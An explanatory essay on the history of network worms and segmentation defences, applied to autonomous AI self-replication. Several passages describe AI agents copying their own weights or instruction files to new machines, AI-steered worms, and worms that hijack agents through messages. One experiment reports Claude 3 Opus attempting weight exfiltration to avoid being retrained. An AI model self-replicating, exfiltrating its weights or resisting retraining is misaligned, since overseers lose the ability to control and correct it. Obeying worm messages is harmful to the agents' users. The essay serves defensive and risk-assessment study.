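# What the history of network worms says about autonomous AI replication across segmented networks

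## Worms, network boundaries and AI systems that copy themselves

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself to other machines, over a network or on removable media such as USB sticks. On the night of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, written by Cornell University graduate student Robert T. Morris, spread across the Internet and disrupted many of its largest sites within hours. The Internet then joined about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, government laboratories and research companies. Worms have been running into firewalls, internal network divisions and physically separate networks ever since, and their history is the longest record of how such boundaries hold up against code that copies itself. That record is newly useful because AI systems can now copy themselves too, under test conditions.

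The three best sources on the Morris worm, all from the period, disagree on what to call it. *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), by Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped to organise the response, calls it a worm. Spafford's reason is that it could run independently and pass on a fully working version of itself, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), by Eichin and Rochlis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that took the program apart, calls it a virus after a discussion of biology. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated for Congress, also used "virus" in *Computer Security* (1989), following popular use. Spafford's term became the standard one. His later retrospective, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, describes the worm as the first major network-wide attack on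 computer systems.

### What the Morris worm did

The program collected the names of other machines from the computer it was running on, broke into those it could, and started a copy there that did the same. It broke in by exploiting two flaws in common system software and by guessing passwords. Some sites told Spafford that more than half of their passwords were guessed quickly. It also used a convenience feature through which machines on a local network accepted one another's users without a password. According to GAO, once the worm had one machine on a local network, this feature let it spread quickly to the rest. The worm could run on only two families of computer, both with versions of the Unix operating system that came from Berkeley.

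The worm destroyed no files, but it brought machines down by infecting them repeatedly. Each copy was programmed to look for other copies on the same machine so that surplus ones would quit. The check often failed, and one copy in seven skipped it. At the University of Utah, the load on a gateway machine (roughly, the number of programs waiting for the processor) climbed to 100, when it was usually below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed. Eichin and Rochlis attribute the worm's downfall to this overloading, which made people notice it.

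The figure of about 6,000 infected machines, usually given in histories of the event, is based on a guess. On the Thursday evening, a day after the release, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis later admitted that the 10 per cent was "a pure guess, but seemed reasonable at the time". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 computers to get 6,000. GAO found no official count, because no organisation was responsible for making one, and noted that other sites did not have MIT's proportion of vulnerable machines. It cited a Harvard researcher who had asked users across the network and estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5 per cent of machines also comes to under 3,000.

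The lower estimates deserve more trust, since at least one of them came from asking people, but they are also uncertain. According to an early message from Stanford, the worm was on most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone accounts for a large part of the Harvard researcher's range. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in twelve hours, but the worm could not enter any of its machines. Infection rates varied too much between sites for any single site's rate to represent the whole Internet.

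### Cutting the connection

Many sites responded by disconnecting from the network. Some left only one or two computers running, to study the worm and keep in touch with other sites. Boston University cut its external links. MIT's Media Lab shut its gateway at 11:40 on the first night, came back by three in the morning, and went off again from late Thursday morning until Friday afternoon. At 11:30 on Thursday morning the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between Milnet, the unclassified military network, and Arpanet, its research counterpart, and kept them closed for almost a day.

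This worked in the narrow sense. Eichin and Rochlis reviewed the defences people tried and rated full isolation as inconvenient but simple and very effective. Turning off mail alone, the first reaction at many sites, did not stop the worm, because it had other ways in. Timing also mattered. The Milnet links closed more than eighteen hours after the release, long after the worm had infected machines at an Army laboratory.

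Isolation also did not remove the worm from a site that was already infected. At the MIT Statistics Center, the worm entered one workstation through a guest account with a weak password, then infected every other machine there. The staff tried for some time to remove it, but the machines kept reinfecting one another.

Disconnecting also cut sites off from the people who were working out how to stop the worm. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning with three steps for blocking it. A relay machine on the message's route was offline for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay there at twenty hours, though the time stamps they print show the warning reaching MIT at about six on Saturday morning, about fifty hours after Sudduth posted it. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning reached the University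 of Maryland at nine that night. Berkeley and MIT never disconnected, and their groups were able to work on the program together. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble had hurt themselves and the community. GAO was milder, saying that disconnecting was effective in the short run but impeded communication about fixes. More than three weeks later, some sites were still offline because of doubts about the security of their own systems.

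Some of the harm from disconnecting was specific to 1988, because warnings and repairs travelled over the same network as the worm and few people had a second channel ready. A defender who can receive repairs by another route loses less by disconnecting.

The worm failed to cross two boundaries. Classified military and government systems had no physical connection to the Internet, and GAO reports that the worm did not affect them. The worm also never spread from the Internet to other types of network, because it had no code for using the gateways that connected them. A more versatile program might have got through the gateways, but it still could not have reached the classified systems over a network.

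### Segments, firewalls and air gaps

To illustrate the vocabulary of network boundaries, suppose a small manufacturing firm has arranged its fifty computers as follows.

| Part of the firm | Machines | What may cross its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 30 desktop computers | Web and email traffic to and from the Internet; files to and from the file server |
| Server room | 8 servers, including a file server, an update server and one machine with powerful graphics processors | File requests from the office; software updates to every networked machine |
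| Workshop | 10 computers that run machine tools | Software updates; a remote connection for the company that supplies the tools |
| Design room | 2 computers that hold confidential drawings | No network traffic; staff carry files in and out on USB sticks |

The office, the server room and the workshop are segments. Segmentation means dividing a network into such parts and restricting the traffic between them. Firewalls, which are devices or programs that let through only the traffic their rules allow, enforce these restrictions. The firm has one facing the Internet and others between its segments. The design room has an air gap, meaning that no network connection links it to other networks. Every entry in the right-hand column that lets something across a boundary is a permitted path, which is a route that the rules or the users allow. Both the USB stick and the supplier's connection are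 permitted paths.

Suppose one desktop computer in the office catches a worm. If the worm spreads from there to other machines inside the firm, that is lateral movement, which is what happened at the Statistics Center. On a flat network, which has no internal divisions, every machine can reach every other, so the worm could try to infect all 47 of the other networked machines. With the firm's segments in place, it can try only 29 other desktops and the file server.

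Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. When the number is below 1 the outbreak dies out. For a worm in its early stages a rough version is

*R* = *n* × *v*

where *n* is the number of machines that one copy can reach and *v* is the share of them that it can break into. If the worm can enter one machine in ten, *R* is 4.7 on the flat network and 3.0 in the segmented office. In the workshop, where a copy could reach only nine neighbours, *R* is 0.9, and the worm would tend to fizzle out. The sum is crude. It treats all machines as alike, and it leaves out which machine the worm gets into. A worm that took over the update server would have a permitted path to the other 47 networked machines at once.

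### Three things that people call AI replication

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. An agent is a model with additional software that lets it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. This definition doesn't specify what the agent has to copy, but that determines what a firewall would have to stop.

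The most demanding version is weight copying, in which a model transfers its own weights to another machine and starts them running there. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks the task into four parts: obtaining the weights, getting them to run on a new machine, acquiring the money or computing power to keep going, and staying on that machine without coming back under human control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used one model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs graphics processors with enough memory to run them. That leaves one possible host out of fifty in the example firm.

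The model also needs access to its own weights, which many models lack. Customers use commercial models such as Claude and GPT over the Internet, while the weights stay with the developer. In experiments by Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade, those models therefore copied and installed an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, instead of themselves.

Copying an agent's instructions moves far less data than copying its model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, as its example. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, and each agent relies on a model that a company hosts elsewhere. In the essay's harmless illustration, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server and goes to bed. The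 agent sets up the server, installs the freely available framework, copies its files across and starts the duplicate. The weights that Palisade's agents had to move were more than two million times larger than these files.

Almost any computer can host such a copy if it can reach the company that runs the model. In the example firm, an office desktop could host one because it has web access, but a workshop computer could not. Because the agent depends on an outside model, the model's provider could cut it off, although the agent may be able to switch to another provider. The essay considers instruction copying less dangerous than weight copying but expects it sooner. It credits RepliBench with describing the idea earlier under the label "API only" (an API is the interface through which programs use a hosted model).

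A person releases an AI-steered worm, and an AI model directs it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one inside a contained laboratory network, using an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine the worm meets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of worm from those that carry only a fixed prompt, a piece of text that gets AI assistants to pass it on. Guan and colleagues' Toronto worm uses elements of both weight copying and instruction copying. It installs the model itself on infected machines with a suitable graphics processor. On weaker machines it installs only its own program, which sends queries to the better-equipped ones. A copy on one of the firm's desktops would need a connection to the graphics machine in the server room, or to an infected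 machine outside, and the firewalls would have to allow that traffic.

### Capability and propensity

Air and colleagues distinguish the capability to self-replicate (whether a system can succeed if it tries) from the propensity to do so (whether it tries). Their experiments tested only capability, because the prompts told the agents to break in and make copies.

There is less evidence on propensity, and it is harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that the main barriers to models escaping human oversight may be their limited capabilities rather than their motivations. It was referring to experiments such as one, which Air and colleagues also cite, in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after experimenters had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The control rate was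 0.5 per cent. Yet the Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The two findings are compatible because models make the attempt in situations that experimenters have constructed, and nobody has shown how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

An ordinary worm tries to spread because its author wrote it to. Morris's program was written to try to break into other machines and, as Spafford observed, had no mechanism to halt its spread. The history of worms is therefore evidence about what happens once code attempts to cross a network boundary, but not about whether an AI agent would make the attempt. That gap matters little for an AI-steered worm, since a person supplies the intention. For an agent that might copy its weights or instructions on its own initiative, any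 forecast also needs an estimate, from another source, of how likely the agent is to try.

The question is what we can infer about each kind of AI replication from the record of worms at network boundaries, assuming that something is trying to replicate. The Morris worm arrived as three files, needed nothing from outside once it was running, and had a fixed list of ways in, whereas an AI-steered worm isn't limited to such a list. Copied weights are enormous and need hardware that most machines lack. Copied instructions fit almost anywhere but stop working if they lose their connection to the model. Some of these differences should make a boundary more effective than it was against worms, and others should make it less effective.

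## The case that segmentation contains self-propagating code

A worm can attack only the machines it can reach. People who trust segmentation to contain AI replication start from this fact, because it holds however skilled the attacker is. Even a program that can find a flaw in any computer has to exchange traffic with that computer to exploit the flaw, and it cannot do so if a firewall drops the traffic.

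Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, describe their test environment as a "worst-case flat network" and write that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach". This is a prediction, since they ran the worm only on that flat network, but they have a good reason for it. The worm works out a new attack for each target, so repairing one flaw no longer stops it, whereas a firewall rule can work without anyone knowing which flaw the worm will use next.

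Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, illustrate the point with SMBGhost, a flaw in Windows file sharing that let attackers run programs of their choice. Suppose a firm's database servers accept database queries and refuse file-sharing traffic. Even if nobody at the firm knows the servers have the flaw, no other machine can connect to the file-sharing service that contains it.

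### What the agencies advise

Government security agencies give advice based on the same reasoning. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), assumes that intruders will get in, or already have, and that the network's design must limit the damage. Microsegmentation means dividing a network into very small segments, sometimes a single machine or application. It is part of zero trust, the wider principle that a machine should not be trusted just because it is inside the network. In CISA's example, a conventional data centre puts all its servers in one segment, where any compromised computer in the organisation may be able to reach them. Under microsegmentation, each server can communicate only with the servers it needs. CISA lists better containment of malware among the benefits, and expects a compromised machine to affect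 a smaller "blast area".

The US National Security Agency (NSA) makes a similar case in *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), using the 2013 breach at the retailer Target as an example. Criminals stole login details from a heating and ventilation company that had access to Target's network to monitor energy use and temperatures. They then reached the tills and took the details of about 40 million payment cards. Citing public reports, NSA argues that segmentation could have prevented this, since a heating contractor has no need to reach a payment system. The breach is a good example of lateral movement in general, but it is weaker evidence about worms because people carried out the attack using stolen passwords. There is also no way to test whether segmentation would have stopped it.

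In 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. The guidance covers factories, power plants and other sites where computers control machinery. It describes segmentation as a way to contain a threat in the zone where it starts. A sensor might be allowed to communicate with its own controller but with nothing else, even in the same zone. Without segmentation, a contractor who connects remotely to service one machine may be able to reach all the others.

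None of the agencies presents segmentation as sufficient by itself. CISA writes that segmentation does not replace other defences or vulnerability management. It tells organisations to work out how an adversary could bypass a boundary, so that they can at least monitor the route. NCSC regards segmentation around obsolete equipment as temporary, until the owner replaces the equipment.

### The epidemic threshold

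No organisation can block every path through its network, because the network has to carry traffic. But blocking every path may not be necessary. In epidemic models, an outbreak dies out if its reproduction number is below 1, meaning that each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, even if some attempts to cross boundaries succeed.

Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2006), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, give a simple model. Each infected machine tries once to infect each of its neighbours, meaning the machines to which it has a direct path. Each attempt succeeds with probability β. The infected machine then drops out, because someone has repaired or disconnected it or because it has no neighbours left to try. If every machine has *d* neighbours, the reproduction number *R* is at most β × *d*, the same sum as the earlier *n* × *v*. The first machine infects *R*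 others, those infect *R*² between them, and so on. When *R* is below 1 these numbers shrink, and the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

The model also works with whole segments in place of machines. Suppose each infected segment has permitted paths to four others the worm has not yet reached, and the worm crosses each path with probability 0.2 before defenders detect it and shut it out. The reproduction number is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the expected outbreak is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 segments, including the first. At a crossing probability of 0.3, the reproduction number is 1.2, and the outbreak can grow until few uninfected segments remain within reach.

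| Chance of crossing each path | Reproduction number | New segments in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.16, 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 | 25 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20, 1.44, 1.73 | No fixed limit |

This is why advocates of segmentation think a leaky boundary is still useful. Halving the chance of crossing from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the expected outbreak by two thirds. When the chance is 0.3, removing one path in four lowers the reproduction number from 1.2 to 0.9. The table also shows how small the margin is near the threshold. Raising the chance from 0.20 to 0.24, a difference that no defender could measure in advance, makes the expected outbreak five times larger. Even a contained outbreak can do a lot of damage. If each segment holds 20 machines and the worm takes all of them, an outbreak that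 reaches five segments infects 100 machines.

Above the threshold, a large outbreak is possible but not certain. With four paths and a crossing probability of 0.3, about 60 per cent of outbreaks would still die out by chance, most of them in the first few rounds. Many real paths run both ways, in which case one of the four leads back to the segment the worm came from. With only three new paths, the reproduction number after the first round is 0.9 and the expected outbreak is 13 segments. Draief and colleagues give a more extreme case, a ring in which each machine can reach only its two neighbours. Even at a crossing probability of 0.9, which makes *R* 1.8, the expected outbreak does not grow with the size of the ring, because the worm eventually fails once in each direction and has no other route.

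Flat networks offer no such protection. By the formula that Draief and colleagues use for large networks of this kind, an outbreak with a reproduction number of 1.2 will infect about 31 per cent of machines if it takes hold. Without its segments, the example firm would have a reproduction number of 4.7, and the share would be about 99 per cent.

The model favours the defender by assuming that each attempt to cross a boundary is independent. If an organisation buys all its firewalls from one manufacturer and configures them identically, they tend to fail together. If a single flaw opens all of them, a crossing probability of 0.2 means the worm has a one in five chance of getting through every path it meets. The average is still 0.8 new segments, but in one case out of five the reproduction number is 4.

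### A server connected to everything

Real networks are uneven, and the simple calculation goes wrong when a few machines have far more connections than the rest. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, 2005) derives a condition that covers uneven networks too. In its model, a cured machine can catch the worm again, as happened at MIT's Statistics Center in 1988. The condition uses the spectral radius in place of the number of neighbours. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are connected, and it roughly measures how fast the number of possible routes multiplies as routes get longer. When every machine has four neighbours, the spectral radius is 4.

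The outbreak dies out quickly if

infection rate × spectral radius < cure rate

where the infection rate applies to each connection. "Quickly" means that the expected time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. Draief and colleagues find the same threshold for machines that cannot catch the worm twice, with the crossing probability β in place of the ratio of the two rates.

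A network of 100 segments with four paths each has a spectral radius of 4. Adding one management server, which installs updates and changes settings in every segment, gives each segment only one more path but raises the spectral radius to about 12.2. At a crossing probability of 0.2, the product of the two rises from 0.8 to 2.4. A worm that starts in one segment now has a better than 40 per cent chance of reaching the server. If it does, it infects 20 segments directly from there, on average, and these infect their neighbours, bringing the total to more than 40 of the 100 segments, compared with at most 5 without the server.

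Draief and colleagues analyze the pure form of this problem, a star in which every machine connects only to a hub. If the worm starts at the hub of a star with *n* machines, it infects 1 + β(*n* − 1) of them on average, counting the hub. The outbreak grows in proportion to the size of the network, so there is no threshold to get below.

Such hubs are common. Basta and colleagues found that a few machines in the networks of a university and a care organisation still had very many connections after microsegmentation. These machines ran common management services such as backup, user account directories and network address lookup. The tools that enforce segmentation can create another hub. The NSA recommends controlling segments from a central system but warns that the controller can become a priority target.

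The agencies recommend making the hub much harder to enter than any other part of the network. CISA wants stringent controls and monitoring on the management network, and NCSC's *Network security fundamentals* recommends considering segmentation for the interfaces through which administrators configure equipment. Under NCSC's "browse down" rule, administrators manage a system only from a device they trust at least as much as the system itself. In the example, if the chance of crossing from a segment to the server were cut from 0.2 to 0.01, the worm would reach the server in fewer than one outbreak in twenty. That standard is hard to meet for a machine that has to communicate with the whole organisation, and meeting it would not stop a worm that reaches the server from outside, for instance through a supplier.

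### Blocking, slowing and exposing a worm

Advocates use "contain" for three different effects, and only one of them is independent of the attacker's skill.

If a firewall blocks all traffic from the office to the workshop, including traffic relayed through other machines, a worm in the office cannot infect the workshop over the network. This is as true of a worm directed by a language model as of the one a student wrote in 1988. Blocking protects only the segments that no chain of permitted paths reaches, and only if the firewall itself is sound. The epidemic threshold gives a weaker guarantee, because the crossing probability depends partly on how good the worm is at breaking in. With four fresh paths per segment, the defender needs that probability to stay below 0.25. A worm that always succeeded would eventually reach every segment connected to its starting point by any chain of permitted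 paths.

Segmentation slows a worm by adding steps to its path. In the flat versions of Basta and colleagues' two networks, an intruder could reach any machine in one step. After microsegmentation, the average was just over two steps and the maximum three, since a user's computer could reach a web server but not the database behind it. This delay helps only if defenders use it to find and isolate infected segments. Suppose a worm has a 5 per cent chance each day of getting through a given path. If defenders need four days to isolate an infected segment, the chance of crossing is about 0.19 and the reproduction number, with four paths, is 0.74. If they need seven days with the same firewalls, the chance is 0.30 and the reproduction number is 1.2. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its test network, which is slow enough for differences of this size to matter, though Guan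 and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as hardware and models improve.

Segmentation also makes spread easier to detect. On a flat network, one desktop computer contacting thirty others may look like ordinary business. If a sensor is allowed to contact only its controller, any attempt to reach something else is suspicious, and the firewall that blocks the connection can log it. NCSC calls for continuous monitoring of traffic within and between segments, both to check that the rules work and to catch early signs of compromise. It adds that industrial systems suit such monitoring because their normal traffic is repetitive. A worm that uses only permitted connections, at normal times and in normal amounts, would be harder to notice.

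Segmentation also lets defenders choose what to disconnect. NCSC points out that a flat site under attack can do little except cut all its external connections. Many sites did this in 1988 and missed the warnings and repairs as a result. A segmented site can withdraw one supplier's access and leave the others connected. It may also be able to keep a data diode running, which is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so that engineers can still monitor the machinery while everything else is isolated.

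### What anyone has measured

Few independent studies have measured how much segmentation achieves. In *How segmented is my network?*, Dube (2026) aimed to review all the research, which was feasible because so few people study the subject directly. Dube found no accepted measure of how segmented a network is, and concluded that practitioners lack "objective evidence to support segmentation decisions or investments". The review includes a 2025 experiment in which firewalls between zones reduced successful lateral movement during a simulated attack, and a 2020 smart-home study in which stronger segmentation led to fewer compromised devices. It lists no study comparing real worm outbreaks in segmented and unsegmented organisations.

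Evidence on security measures in general is also thin. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies of whether security measures work and noted that no authority collects such evidence and ranks the measures. Attack surface management (finding and reducing the points open to attack) and prompt patching consistently came out best. Segmentation could count as a form of attack surface management, so it is hard to judge segmentation from this result.

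The most detailed figures come from Basta and colleagues, one of whom worked for ditno, a company that sells microsegmentation. They calculated what an attacker could reach with and without microsegmentation, based on the computers and firewall rules of the two organisations they studied, but did not observe an actual attack.

| Measure | University (300 machines) | Care organisation (238 machines) |
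|---|---|---|
| Permitted direct connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted direct connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs connected by any chain of steps | 5.6% | 27.3% |

This table supports both sides of the argument. Direct connections fell by about 95 per cent, so the average university machine could reach about 13 others instead of 299. By simple arithmetic, a worm needs to break into only one machine in 300 to keep spreading on the flat network, and about one in 13 on the segmented network. The hubs probably make the true requirement lower. But an attacker who could break into any machine, and had time to move step by step, could still get from almost any machine at the university to almost any other. The authors attribute the university's smaller improvement to its larger number of highly connected management services.

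Their estimate of overall risk at the university, which accounts for how serious each machine's flaws are, fell by an average of 20 per cent. That is much less than their headline improvement of 60 to 90 per cent, and they explain the gap by noting that segmentation leaves the flaws in place. The comparison also favours segmentation, because they assumed that every machine on the flat network would accept every kind of connection from every other, which few real networks allow.

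Dube proposes a simpler measure, the share of all machine pairs that the rules bar from communicating directly. An organisation can estimate it to within ten percentage points by testing 97 random pairs, whatever the size of its network. Dube acknowledges that the measure does not account for hubs. In the example with 100 segments, adding the management server lowers the score only from 96 to 94 per cent, but an outbreak that was expected to reach 5 segments could then reach more than 40.

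The same percentage score also leaves each machine with more connections in a larger network. Dube suggests that financial firms might aim for a score of at least 60 per cent. In a firm with 10,000 machines, that score leaves the average machine with direct access to 4,000 others, so a worm that could break into one machine in 4,000 would sustain itself. To limit each machine to 13 neighbours, as at the university, the firm would have to block direct access between about 99.9 per cent of pairs.

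## The case that boundaries only delay the spread

A firewall that blocks a route outright works against any worm, but most routes inside a working organisation have to stay open for something. Sceptics of segmentation argue that a worm will eventually get through one of these, so a boundary affects when an infection happens rather than whether it does. Suppose a worm has a 5 per cent chance each day of getting through a given path, and nobody finds or removes it. The chance that it has crossed by day *t* is

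1 − 0.95^*t*

which is 51 per cent after two weeks, 79 per cent after thirty days and 95 per cent after sixty. A second boundary of the same quality behind the first raises the average wait from 20 days to 40, but the worm still gets through in the end.

The argument has three premises: useful networks need permitted paths across their boundaries, people add paths that nobody documents, and the devices that enforce the boundaries run software that has flaws.

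### From the crunchy shell to zero trust

*The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990), an engineer's account of his own network at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, contains the best-known criticism of perimeter defence. For two years, one gateway machine was the company's only official link to the Internet. It kept out the Morris worm in 1988 because it ran neither of the two programs whose flaws the worm exploited. But because of the gateway, nobody outside had ever tested the machines behind it, and Cheswick called the result "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". A sweep of 1,300 internal machines at about that time found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. A worm that could use all those holes would have kept spreading if each copy could reach just five machines.

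Cheswick strengthened his network's boundary by putting an outer machine on the Internet and letting it use only a few services on an inner machine. He assumed that attackers might take over the outer machine completely. He acknowledged that an intruder who took over both machines could attack the rest of the network, and that employees could bring in infected programs, so his team kept scanning the internal machines for security holes.

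Twenty years later, *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) turned the complaint into the doctrine of zero trust. Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wanted organisations to give users only the access their jobs require, and to inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic. His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker whose access to credit bureaus' systems let criminals steal about 30,000 identities. A worm on a permitted path poses a similar problem because its connections look legitimate, though Kindervag was not writing about worms.

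The idea is now official policy. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), the standard account from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls perimeter security insufficient because attackers can move laterally unhindered once they are inside. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes 19 example systems that the institute built with 24 collaborators.

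Both sides of the segmentation debate can cite zero trust in support. Zero trust rejects reliance on one large perimeter, but Rose and colleagues list microsegmentation, which creates many small perimeters, as one way to implement it. The sceptical argument goes further than Kindervag did, because its three premises also apply to the small perimeters.

### Useful networks need permitted paths

The most general form of the permitted-path argument is older than the Morris worm. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) considered systems where users share information, anything A passes to B can go on to C, and recipients can run what they receive as a program. In such a system, an infection can reach everyone connected to its starting point by a chain of sharing, a set called the transitive closure. Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, and that isolation is unacceptable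 to people who want to benefit from the work of others.

This result describes what an infection can reach, but not how likely it is to get there or how quickly. It also allows for partitions, since an infection cannot leave a group whose members share nothing with outsiders. But few groups in a modern organisation are that isolated. At the university that Basta and colleagues studied, chains of permitted connections linked almost all the machines even after microsegmentation.

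Cohen also showed that a boundary can work as designed and still let an infection through. In 1984 he tested a virus on a computer with a military-style security policy, which stopped secrets from flowing down to users with lower clearance. The policy allowed information to flow upwards, so the virus moved from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting a flaw.

The ILOVEYOU worm showed the same thing on a large scale. It began spreading on 4 May 2000 as an email attachment, usually from someone the recipient knew. When a recipient opened the attachment, the worm mailed itself to every address in their address book in Microsoft Outlook, a widely used email program. By 8 May, CERT/CC (2000), the incident response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had reports of more than 500,000 affected computers at over 650 sites. Firewalls let the worm through because it was ordinary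 email. In the formula *R* = *n* × *v*, *n* was the number of people in an address book, whichever segments their computers were in. For a user with 100 people in their address book, *R* exceeded 1 if more than one of them opened the attachment.

Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told the US Senate that only 7 of the 20 federal agencies GAO contacted had escaped widespread infection, largely because they used email software other than Outlook. Many agencies tried to filter out messages containing the worm's name, but at least 14 versions of the worm soon appeared, and those with new subject lines got past the filters. Some filters also blocked warnings that mentioned the worm, so agencies missed some of the advice about the outbreak, as disconnected sites had in 1988.

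Firewalls did help in some places. A supplier warned the Federal Emergency Management Agency at 7:46 that morning, and the agency limited the damage by restricting the size of what could pass through its firewalls. Nextgov's *Security sentries late on Love alert* (2000) quotes an official describing a limit of this kind, set at 10 kilobytes because the worm's message was about 15. The Department of Veterans Affairs shut down email for 24 hours. At the Census Bureau, the worm reached five headquarters computers but did not endanger the census data, which was on a mainframe with no outside access to email.

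These cases support the premise for email and any other service that exists to accept content from outside. The premise is weaker for narrow paths, such as when designers replace a general connection with a program that relays a single service. *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* notes that this approach is less flexible, because someone has to write a relay for each service. Cohen also identified an exception for systems that can display what they receive but cannot run it, since they cannot catch an infection from it. Email that only displayed text would have met this condition, but Outlook users could run a program by opening an attachment.

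### People add paths that nobody documents

Cheswick writes that AT&T had a second, unguarded link to the Internet in 1988, in addition to its gateway. The worm did not come through it because few machines at the other end had a record of the link, and their operators shut them down in time. "We got lucky", he wrote. He later wrote that the company watched constantly for unofficial links, because guarding the official gateways achieves little if another way in is open.

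Such paths appear partly because security gets in people's way. In writing about a prototype secure network from the company Trusted Information Systems, Avolio warned that legitimate users often bypass cumbersome security measures to get their work done. Forgotten or informal routes also feature in later, better-known cases, including the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and Stuxnet.

It is hard to say how common these paths are, because they are unrecorded and the known cases are mostly those that an incident or a search exposed. Forgotten links also support the sceptics' conclusion less than the need for permitted paths does, because an organisation that finds a forgotten link can close it without giving up a service it meant to provide. Until then, internal boundaries limit where the link leads. AT&T had few such boundaries, so its second link could have exposed its whole internal network.

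### The boundary device is software too

On the evening of 19 March 2004, a worm called Witty began infecting computers through the firewalls meant to protect them. It exploited a flaw in the part of several Internet Security Systems products that examined incoming traffic. Shannon and Moore (2004) tracked the worm in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* using a large block of unused Internet addresses, where almost any incoming traffic is a sign of something wrong.

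The company had announced the flaw and released corrected versions only the day before. Witty infected 110 machines in the first ten seconds, from which Shannon and Moore concluded that its author had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled some machines. Within about 45 minutes it had infected most of the roughly 12,000 machines they estimated were vulnerable. Using an uncommon product therefore gave little protection, even though vulnerable machines held only about one in 360,000 of all possible Internet addresses at the time. The worm also overwrote random parts of each victim's hard disk, and after twelve hours half the infected machines were inactive.

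Every victim was running security software, and the worm also reached machines on internal networks by infecting firewall devices. Similar firewalls failed on the same evening because all the affected products shared one flaw.

However, other firewalls may have limited the damage. In *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) considered the figure of 12,000 too low because some machines corrupted themselves before anyone could observe them, and others were behind additional firewalls that may have stopped them from attacking the outside world. The post also mentions unconfirmed reports of fairly large infections inside companies. If both points are right, the outer firewalls confined some infections without protecting the networks behind them.

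Witty also exposes a problem for zero trust. Kindervag wanted organisations to inspect all traffic, but a device that inspects traffic has to process whatever an attacker sends, and Witty exploited a mistake in that kind of code. A simple rule that drops a whole category of traffic needs less code and gives an attacker less to exploit. Cheswick had already applied this lesson when he removed non-essential programs from his gateway and relied as little as possible on suppliers' code. The premise is therefore true of all boundary devices, but it is much more worrying for those that inspect traffic in detail than for those that apply simple rules.

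### Worms that travel as messages between AI agents

AI agents weaken Cohen's exception for systems that only display text. An agent built on a language model reads text to decide what to do, so a message can act on it much as a program acts on a computer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) argues that no patch can remove this weakness, because worms that spread through such messages exploit instruction following, the feature that makes agents useful. Ten of the 15 academic schemes for financial trading it examined passed free text between agents.

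*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. The worm takes over existing agents, so it doesn't need to copy a model's weights or set up a new agent. It succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five language models, with rates from 40 to 84 per cent depending on the model. A trial counted as a success only if the receiving agent retained the worm, carried out the worm's test task and passed the worm on. In separate tests, some infections continued through a chain of five agents.

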